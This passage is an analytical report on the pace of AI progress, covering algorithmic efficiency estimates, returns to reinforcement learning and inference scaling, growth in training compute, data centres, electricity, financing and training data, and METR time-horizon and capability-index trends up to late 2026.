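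Scale explains much of the gap. The team trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute used to train a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the move from Kaplan's split of parameters and data to Chinchilla's for 3.7, and the remaining inventions for 2.6. Together they multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total is only about 20. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 3,360 figure depends on a long extrapolation, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change it a lot.

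If this is right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm it is measured against. In a series of ever-larger modern Transformers, with no new inventions between models, training efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but does not rise at all relative to plain Transformers. A developer that already uses Transformers and multiplies its compute by 100 therefore gets only the gain that the Transformer scaling law predicts. A forecaster who also adds the historical factor of nearly three a year for better methods may overestimate progress, since part of that factor came from running an old invention on more compute.

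Better data may account for much of the rest. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the gains from two changes in small training runs. One replaced the 2019 GPT-2 model recipe with that of the recent open model OLMo 2, and the other replaced the 2019 dataset OpenWebText with the 2025 dataset UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while UltraFineWeb is drawn from the whole web and filtered by a trained classifier. Better data produced most of the gain, though Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models mattered little. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) likewise suggests that what is called "algorithmic progress" may be mostly better data.

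Estimates of the current rate differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimate that the rate for frontier models' capability is about six times a year, but their uncertainty runs from one, which would mean no progress, to 50. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the work of Gundlach's team, estimates about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests that the rate might be 60 times a year, based on the cheapest model to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025.

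| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Pretraining, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023, from published models | 2.83 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Reaching a given capability, among frontier models | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
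| MIRI | Matching an existing model, later training included | 16 to 60 times |

The last row describes followers, who can train on the outputs of the leading models and already know which methods work, so they can cut costs faster than the leaders can advance. For the leaders, better methods alone would equal a hundredfold increase in compute in about two and a half years at the estimate of six times a year, but would take almost ten years at the estimate of 1.6 times.

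### Returns to reinforcement learning

The first evidence on how RL scales came from a chart that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. It showed how the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, changed with the compute used for RL and with the compute used to answer questions, known as inference compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord (2025) found that about 100 times more inference compute raised the score from 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this fairly well, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

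Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, then made what he calls an educated guess about how RL compares with pretraining. Earlier researchers had estimated that it takes about 1,000 times more inference compute to match 100 times more training compute, which was the usual step between older GPT generations. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it would take a million times more RL compute to match one such step. A hundredfold increase in RL compute would then equal only about a third of a step.

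RL was nonetheless cheap to scale up at first, because developers had spent so little on it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 might raise the total training cost only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 50. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025.

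Returns can also run out on a given set of problems. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, describes experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU hours. Success rates followed S-shaped curves that levelled off at a ceiling. The ceiling differed between training recipes, but many of the finer choices changed only how quickly a model approached it. Near the ceiling, even 100 times more RL achieves little unless the developer finds a better recipe or harder problems.

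Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument but advises caution about the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes, and the slopes depend on a few points. RL recipes have also probably improved since o1. In one smaller experiment that Epoch AI cites, a newer recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO, a common RL method. Developers have also applied RL to more kinds of work, where they can start again from a low base.

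In October 2025 Ord thought that after another tenfold increase, RL would no longer bring gains for little compute. According to Wiblin, the faster progress that began in 2024 had not slowed by July 2026. That counts somewhat against Ord's forecast, though better pretraining and longer answers may have made up for smaller gains from RL.

### Were recent gains bought with longer answers?

Extra inference compute helps even if it is only used to repeat the same attempt. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success is about 10% with ten tries, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, that chance follows an S-curve with a fairly straight middle. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows the same shape in real results, and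 notes that this makes o1's reasoning hard to distinguish from brute force on such a chart.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) tried to separate what RL had taught a model from what the model gained by writing more. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed to be its starting point. He estimated how well the reasoning model would do with answers as short as the older model's. He attributed any improvement at that length to RL and the rest to longer reasoning, which was up to 30 times as long on the first test below.

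| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord worries about the cost of inference. A developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over millions of users, but it pays for inference with every answer. If progress requires more and more inference, AI could eventually cost more than employing the people it might replace.

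Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that running a model can cost more either because it uses more compute on the same task or because the task is bigger. If a person is paid $100 an hour, a model that does one hour of the person's work for $3 and ten hours' work for $30 costs 3% as much as the person in both cases. Greenblatt counts only a rise in that percentage as inference scaling. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrated the idea with made-up data.

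Anders Cairns Woodruff then tested it on METR's results. He estimated the cost of each successful run from the number of tokens and divided it by the cost of a human doing the same task. For tasks near the limit of what each model could do, this ratio stayed around 3% across successive leading models. Time horizons also grew almost as fast when he counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price. Ord had found signs of rising hourly costs in METR's data, but Woodruff argued that Ord had inflated the rate by dividing the budget needed for the longest tasks by a much shorter time horizon. Woodruff's figures may be too low, since models may tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. His finding led Wiblin to withdraw most of his earlier claim that inference scaling might explain over half of the gains in 2025.

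The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Ord's breakdown covers the first move to reasoning models, on questions of fixed difficulty, where longer reasoning accounted for most of the improvement. Woodruff's data cover tasks that grew as the models improved, and the cost of those tasks relative to human labour did not rise.

New abilities that start out expensive also tend to get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million for the same result. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third over those eight months. Some of the measured decline may be misleading, because small models trained to imitate larger ones often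 do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

If the 3% figure is about right, users could spend about 30 times more on each task before AI cost as much as a person. Wiblin thinks this extra spending would raise performance once, after which the old trend would resume. The gain may be modest. For work that is easy to check, Greenblatt's example of plausible returns is that the time horizon doubles with every eightfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, 100 times more compute per task would make the horizon four to five times longer and raise the cost to about three times that of a human.

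## How soon could a developer train with 100 times more computing power?

At recent growth rates, a developer could train a model with 100 times the compute of today's largest models in about three years, around late 2029. If training compute grows only as fast as sales of AI chips, it will take about five years. In roughly two years, better algorithms could have the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute, but researchers dispute how fast algorithms are improving.

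### Growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, 100-fold growth would take about 2.9 years. The dashboard also shows that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would take about 5 years to reach 100-fold. Epoch AI found in June that the record for the most computing power in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold a year, and 100-fold growth would take about 3.9 years.

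| What grows | Growth per year | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 times | 5.0 years |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | 3.9 years |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5 times (range 4 to 6) | 2.9 years (2.6 to 3.3) |
| Effective compute, if algorithms add a factor of 1.6 | 8 times | 2.2 years |
| Effective compute, if algorithms add a factor of 3 | 15 times | 1.7 years |

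Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious growth rate for effective compute, tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from rising investment and 3 times from better algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down to ten. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes two years, and effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade.

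The fivefold rate for training compute is the least certain of the measured growth rates, because it rests mostly on older models. According to Epoch AI, the largest run with a public estimate in mid-2026 was still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. The rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released that month, is only 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though the true figure could be several times higher. Outsiders can't tell whether the largest runs have kept to the trend or fallen well behind it.

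Chip sales are easier to track, and their growth has slowed. They grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip and the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy. The largest cloud and internet companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Together, these would increase the computing power sold about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49), which is close to the present rate. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, which had not yet entered the sales figures in July.

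### Why one run can outgrow the chip supply

A single training run uses a small share of the world's AI chips, so runs can grow for some years by using a larger share. Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI used about 1.7 million. If the 100,000 GPUs used to train GPT-6 Astra were Nvidia B200s, they equaled about 230,000 H100s, or 13% of OpenAI's capacity at that date and 1.4% of the world's.

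OpenAI and Anthropic have been buying or renting chips faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also did more computation per watt, so its computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, or roughly fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Anthropic started with less computing power than OpenAI and has grown faster. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its annual rate of spending therefore rose about 90-fold. Because chips also got cheaper per operation, Anthropic's total computing power has probably grown more than 100-fold in about three years.

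A second hundredfold increase will be harder because developers will start with a larger share of the world's compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together hold 20% of that compute quadruple their capacity every year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

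A developer could still train with much more computing power by concentrating its chips on one run. If it held a third of the world's stock and put half of those chips into one run, that run would be about 12 times larger than one using 1.4% of the stock, but it could make this gain only once. The remaining factor of eight needed to reach 100 would have to come from growth in the stock itself, which would take a little over two years at 2.5-fold a year.

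Keeping up fourfold growth after that would require the whole industry to quadruple its output every year. If computing power per dollar continues to rise 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold annually. Epoch AI expects AI investment of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world economic output. Growing 2.7-fold a year, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise, it still expects progress to continue, because even flat spending would add chips every year and developers could keep improving their methods.

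### Chips and memory

Chip factories have so far raised output quickly. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom, which shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of each quarter's shipments grew even faster, doubling to two million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster.

Other parts of an AI chip are often scarcer than its processor. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, AI chip output depended on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two into one unit. A new processor factory therefore doesn't help much until memory makers and packaging plants expand too.

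Access to chips also differs greatly between countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. The largest American site has about 18 times as much, so a Chinese developer that relied on domestic sites of this kind would need much longer to reach the same scale.

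### Data centres and electricity

That largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI is the AI business formed when SpaceX took over xAI. On 27 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised its estimate for the site from 946 to 1,246 megawatts and from 1.1 million to almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The revision put Colossus 2 ahead of the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which had led with 1,037 megawatts in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. These estimates are based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

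The time needed to train with 100 times more computing power depends on which model is the baseline. At 40% of its top speed, Colossus 2 would perform about 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At that rate, 100 times the computation used to train GPT-4 would take 40 days, while 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4, or 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would take 2.7 years.

The first single site that could train a model with 100 times more computing power in a reasonable time is probably Hyperion, which Meta is building in Louisiana. Epoch AI expects it to be complete in 2028, with a projected capacity of 5.2 million H100-equivalents. Running all of them for nine months at 40% of top speed would perform about 4.8 × 10²⁸ operations, just short of 100 times the number used to train Grok 4. The model would appear in late 2028 at the earliest, and only if Meta used the whole site for one run.

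Gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, so any site opening by the end of 2028 must already be under construction or about to start, and few surprises are likely before then. Known sites suggest that the electrical power of the largest site will grow more slowly than in recent years. It has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but the largest site planned, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is less than twice the power of Colossus 2, and implies a doubling time of about 20 months.

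Developers can exceed the limit on one site by spreading a training run over several. Google did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The sites need fast connections between them because they have to exchange updates to the model during training.

Construction so far fits Epoch AI's August 2024 forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, given limits on electricity, chip production, data and the delays in passing signals between chips. Epoch expected that a single site could supply a run with 1 to 5 gigawatts by then. Two sites passed 1 gigawatt in 2026, four years early. To get from Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, training compute needs to grow only threefold a year. The run would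 occupy about 22 million H100-equivalents, or roughly four sites the size of Hyperion, for nine months.

The world has enough electricity for one such run. Hyperion's computers would use about 13 terawatt-hours in nine months at full power. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), using International Energy Agency figures, reports that all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 0.24% of the energy humanity consumed. The difficulty is getting two gigawatts to one place, which is two and a half times the average demand of the city of San Diego. SpaceXAI avoided waiting for the grid at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that SpaceXAI may have chosen that location to get faster approval.

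Total electricity supply could become a limit later in the decade. The agency projected that data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts for all uses, including video and ordinary business software. AI hardware alone already has a capacity of tens of gigawatts. The records for single sites imply that computing power per watt improves by a little over 40% a year, so if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity it needs grows by about 75% a year. At that rate, even a capacity of 20 gigawatts in 2026 would become almost 190 by 2030. Chips don't always run at full power, but that isn't enough to explain the gap. Either power companies will supply far more than the agency expected, or growth in AI computing will slow before 2030.

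### Money

The cost of the largest training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than their compute. Over the 2.9 years in which compute grows 100-fold, the cost rises about 36-fold. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put the cost of renting an H100 at around $2 an hour in spring 2026 (Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). At that price, with the chips running at 40% of their top speed, training Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would cost roughly $700 million. A run 100 times larger would cost $70 billion today, and about $25 billion in three years if the trend in costs holds.

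A $25 billion training run is within reach of the richest developers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The run would take half of that, and the other half would have to cover experiments and the computers that serve users. If OpenAI's budget kept tripling each year, the run would take only a few per cent of it by 2029.

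Revenue has grown fast enough to make such budgets plausible. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12, or a similar projection) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. This exceeds the roughly $40 billion a year it was spending on compute by the third quarter. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $25 billion in February.

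The hyperscalers that supply them were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). That is about ten times the annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI together. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since the chips also run advertising systems, Google's models and other customers' software, and will earn money for several years. Still, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that five hyperscalers' investment would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from shareholders.

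Lenders have so far been willing to finance large purchases of computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors led by funds managed by Apollo committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

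The interest rates indicate roughly how risky investors think Anthropic is. Most of the debt that Broadcom guarantees pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are repaid last. Investors' willingness to lend that $4.5 billion supports Epoch AI's conclusion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The rest of the evidence is weaker. Broadcom and Google both profit from selling TPUs, so a collapse in demand for AI would hurt the guarantors just when lenders needed them. The arrangement also has to grow several times over to pay for the larger sites of 2028 and 2029, of which Hyperion alone should cost about $78 billion.

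### Training data

If developers increase parameters and data in equal proportion, as the Chinchilla scaling rule recommends, a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute requires about ten times more text. By the same rule, scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B to a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would require about 570 trillion tokens. According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimates that the usable stock of public text is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

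A developer could make up for missing text by building a larger model than is ideal, though each operation would then improve the model less. It could also train on images, video and sound. Genewein and colleagues think that developers may get past the limit fairly smoothly by letting models generate their own data, through reinforcement learning and by acting in simulations and the real world. Such training already uses a large part of the compute for some models, apparently including Grok 4. The shortage of text is therefore unlikely to prevent a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but the run is less likely to bring the gains that scaling laws for pretraining predict, because more of the compute will go into methods whose gains are smaller or less certain.

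### The length of a run

The duration of training runs has also increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because the chips and methods a developer commits to at the start of a very long run become outdated before it ends.

Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date and cannot change its hardware or methods once training starts. With an earlier start it has more time to train, but with worse chips and algorithms. If hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the two together improve 4.05-fold. A run of d years then delivers effective compute in proportion to

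d × 4.05^(−d)

This is largest when d = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. An 18-month run on the same number of chips would deliver about 30% less by the same date.

If the present trend continues, the longest training runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a hundredfold increase would take 3.6 years instead of 2.9. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster. The limit also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If algorithms improve only 1.6-fold a year, developers gain less by waiting for better ones before starting a run, and the best run length is about 16 months.

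### How developers use their chips

A developer with enough chips for a hundredfold run may still use many of them for other work. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Most of the research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of models. A company that cuts back on experiments to enlarge one run risks training a bigger model with worse methods.

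Users are competing for the same hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the world's ability to supply them only three- to fourfold. Rents for AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, rose by about 30% in early 2026. New hardware has eased the pressure somewhat, because running AI agents depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, which have improved faster than raw computing power. According to Epoch AI's November estimate, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Even the 4.6-fold growth is less than half of the estimated growth in demand.

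When customers will pay for every available chip, a developer that does a very large training run gives up the revenue those chips would have earned. SpaceXAI has gone furthest in favouring revenue over training. In 2026 it agreed to rent a competitor, Anthropic, its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal slows SpaceXAI's training, and it speeds up Anthropic's unless Anthropic uses the chips to serve customers.

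Developers may also delay a run for safety. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the decision. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 20% in six weeks, a small part of a hundredfold increase.

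The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and other developers have not stopped training. The group uses "pacing the frontier" for the broader task of controlling when anyone in a country, or in the world, develops AI above a given level of capability. Its *How to pace the US frontier* discusses starting with regulation in the United States, which would also bind Anthropic's American competitors.

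## How fast have measured capabilities been rising?

On METR's measure, the length of task that frontier models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as METR estimated in early 2025. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes two years. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have also risen more than twice as fast as before since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Both trends come mainly from programming and mathematics. Models do worse on work that requires judgment, and researchers have too few measurements to tell how fast that performance is improving.

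### From seven months to 3.6

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave the first estimate. Across models released since 2019, the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line, which adds the same number of minutes every year, or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects the S-shaped curve that many technologies eventually follow, because it has seen no sign of growth levelling off. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

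In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the trend was steeper. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means a doubling every 3.6 months. Costa compared the two versions and found that the new suite placed the models further apart. If older models' horizons come out somewhat shorter and newer models' somewhat longer, the trend can steepen even though each estimate stays within its old margin of error.

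The same post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. Kinniment and colleagues had found no slowdown by 20 November 2026, when METR published results from its new suite of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the two main figures, citing The Information: horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The working week is a rough figure because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

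A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, which would take 24 months at 3.6 months each or 46 months at seven months each. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, a model with a horizon a hundred times as long would appear in September 2028 at the faster rate and in the summer of 2030 at the slower one. Its horizon would be 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

The horizon, or the length of tasks that models can manage, has already grown 100-fold once, in just under three years. In March 2023, GPT-4 could manage tasks of about five minutes, and 100 times that is a little over eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

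Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises little between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the early part of that climb was probably the easiest. This may exaggerate progress in 2023 and 2024, but it can't explain the fast growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already over two hours.

### Scores since GPT-4

GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's index, and a year later, in April 2024, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 1.4 points higher. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, that September. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since advanced at a steady 14 points a year, while models without reasoning gained 6. Despite its extra training compute, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below o1, which had come out two months earlier.

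If the best models had gained only 6 points a year from GPT-4.5 onwards, they would have reached about 147 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now top the index, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong (2026) tried them on the institute's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

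| Model | Released | ECI (90% interval) | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 (121–130) | About 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed by definition) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 (148–153) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 (153–157) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | About a working week (new suite) |

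The two measures give similar rates of progress. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose about 5 points each time the horizon doubled. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra it rose about 4, though the change of suite makes this figure less certain. With the index rising 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.4 to 4.3 months and grow a hundredfold in about two to two and a half years. The agreement between the measures is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely heavily on programming tasks.

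Models with the same index score can have very different horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 matches GPT-5 on the index but has more than twice the horizon. Small differences in index scores also mean little. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in Epoch AI's summer data and 162 in Lee's comparison. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method to get more reliable margins of error (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

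### Testing for a change of pace

An apparent acceleration can come from a few lucky points at the end of a chart. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore ran a more careful test in April on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics results, built from FrontierMath and several sets of competition problems
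- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve using only the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve that follows past results closely but predicts badly.

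On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once, in 2024, or is still accelerating. This affects forecasts for the next few years, because a straight line adds the same 14 points every year while an upward curve adds more each time.

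Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of work, which may be why progress didn't speed up. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could have missed a modest change.

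The cause of the acceleration is unclear, even on the measures that clearly show it. Within a few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and the compute spent on each answer grew, so Epoch AI's test can't separate the effects of these changes. The three measures on which progress sped up also consist mostly of mathematics and programming, which developers have deliberately worked on.

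Lewis (2026) makes a deeper objection in *General capability*. He argues that showing AI is improving faster requires a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for heat, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. If a point on the index is easier to gain at 150 than at 130, a steady rate of real improvement would look like an acceleration. The objection is strongest against curves that bend gradually, because stretching one end of the scale can create or remove a gradual bend. It is weaker against a sudden change of slope, because smoothly stretching the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The break at the first reasoning models is therefore better evidence of a real speed-up than any gradual curve would be.

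### The Mythos jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and for a few weeks it looked like the start of a much faster trend. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the index, which adapts Epoch AI's code and adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Earlier Claude models had risen along a straight line by 13.6 points a year. Mythos scored 5.8 points above that line, a level the earlier trend would have reached about five months later.

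Anthropic measured the change of pace by fitting one line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos, so the higher ratio depends heavily on when Mythos was announced. If Anthropic had announced Mythos a month later with the same score, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

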